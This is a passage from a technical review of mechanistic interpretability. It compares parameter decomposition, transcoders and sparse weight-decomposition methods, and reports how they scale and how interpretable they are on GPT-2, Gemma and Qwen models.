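Researchers choose how many features a transcoder has, and most of those features end up in use. In parameter decomposition, by contrast, Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available subcomponents eightfold, but the number active at least once per million tokens stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. That number may therefore reflect something about the model and not just the researchers' settings.

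If so, the number is surprisingly low for a model that simulates a much larger network. The model has 24 weight matrices, each with a rank of at most 768, so 18,432 rank-one pieces would be enough to write them all exactly, without any sparsity. The decomposition used about 10,000. If the hypothesis were right, we would expect many more mechanisms than dimensions, at least in the MLPs.

However, the method may be undercounting. Bushnaq and colleagues sometimes found a subcomponent doing two unrelated jobs, depending on whether its input was positive or negative. They also describe a toy network with 64 separate circuits whose combined weights can be written as just eight pieces. The basic penalty does not favor separating the circuits. An additional penalty on frequently used subcomponents is meant to fix this, but nobody knows how well it works in a language model.

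The two approaches also make different assumptions. Parameter decomposition looks for mechanisms that are parts of the model's weights and add up to them, whereas under the hypothesis the mechanisms belong to a wider network with its own neurons, which the weights only approximate. These ideas are compatible, since one subcomponent could be the weights that carry out one step of the wider network. But because the parts must add up to the real weights, some of them must contain the interference that a clean copy of the wider network would leave out. Even a perfect decomposition would therefore describe how the model computes without showing that the model approximates a cleaner network.

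### Larger models

Bushnaq and colleagues' method has not worked as well on larger models. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, tried it on one weight matrix in each of three models. They tested whether a language model could identify which of five texts did not activate a given component. Guessing would score 0.20, and the method scored 0.37 on GPT-2 small, 0.20 on Gemma 2 2B and 0.22 on Qwen3-8B.

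Cao and colleagues' own method scored 0.68, 0.62 and 0.57. They also applied it to all 72 matrices in GPT-2 small, with 442,368 components. But the method learns a dictionary of activation features and uses each feature to switch one component on or off, so it shares much of the SAE approach. It drops the requirements that the parts add up to the weights and that they can be removed in any combination. Cao and colleagues show that a transcoder is a special case of their setup, and on Qwen3-8B the transcoder version scored 0.60, about the same as their main method. These results are good evidence that such components can be interpretable in larger models, but not independent of the evidence from dictionaries.

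In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) approximate a weight matrix as the product of two matrices that are mostly zeros, W ≈ AB, without using a dictionary. Each unit between A and B reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. On single matrices, including one from the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-27B, they matched the accuracy of transcoders while using less than 1% as much data, and their circuits usually needed fewer connections. Replacing all the attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small also worked after they fine-tuned the remaining weights.

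This shows that researchers can make a trained model's connections much sparser without training a new network. But nothing between A and B turns a unit off, so nearly every unit is active on every token. The larger sparse network should have few active units as well as readable connections, and this method achieves only the readable connections.
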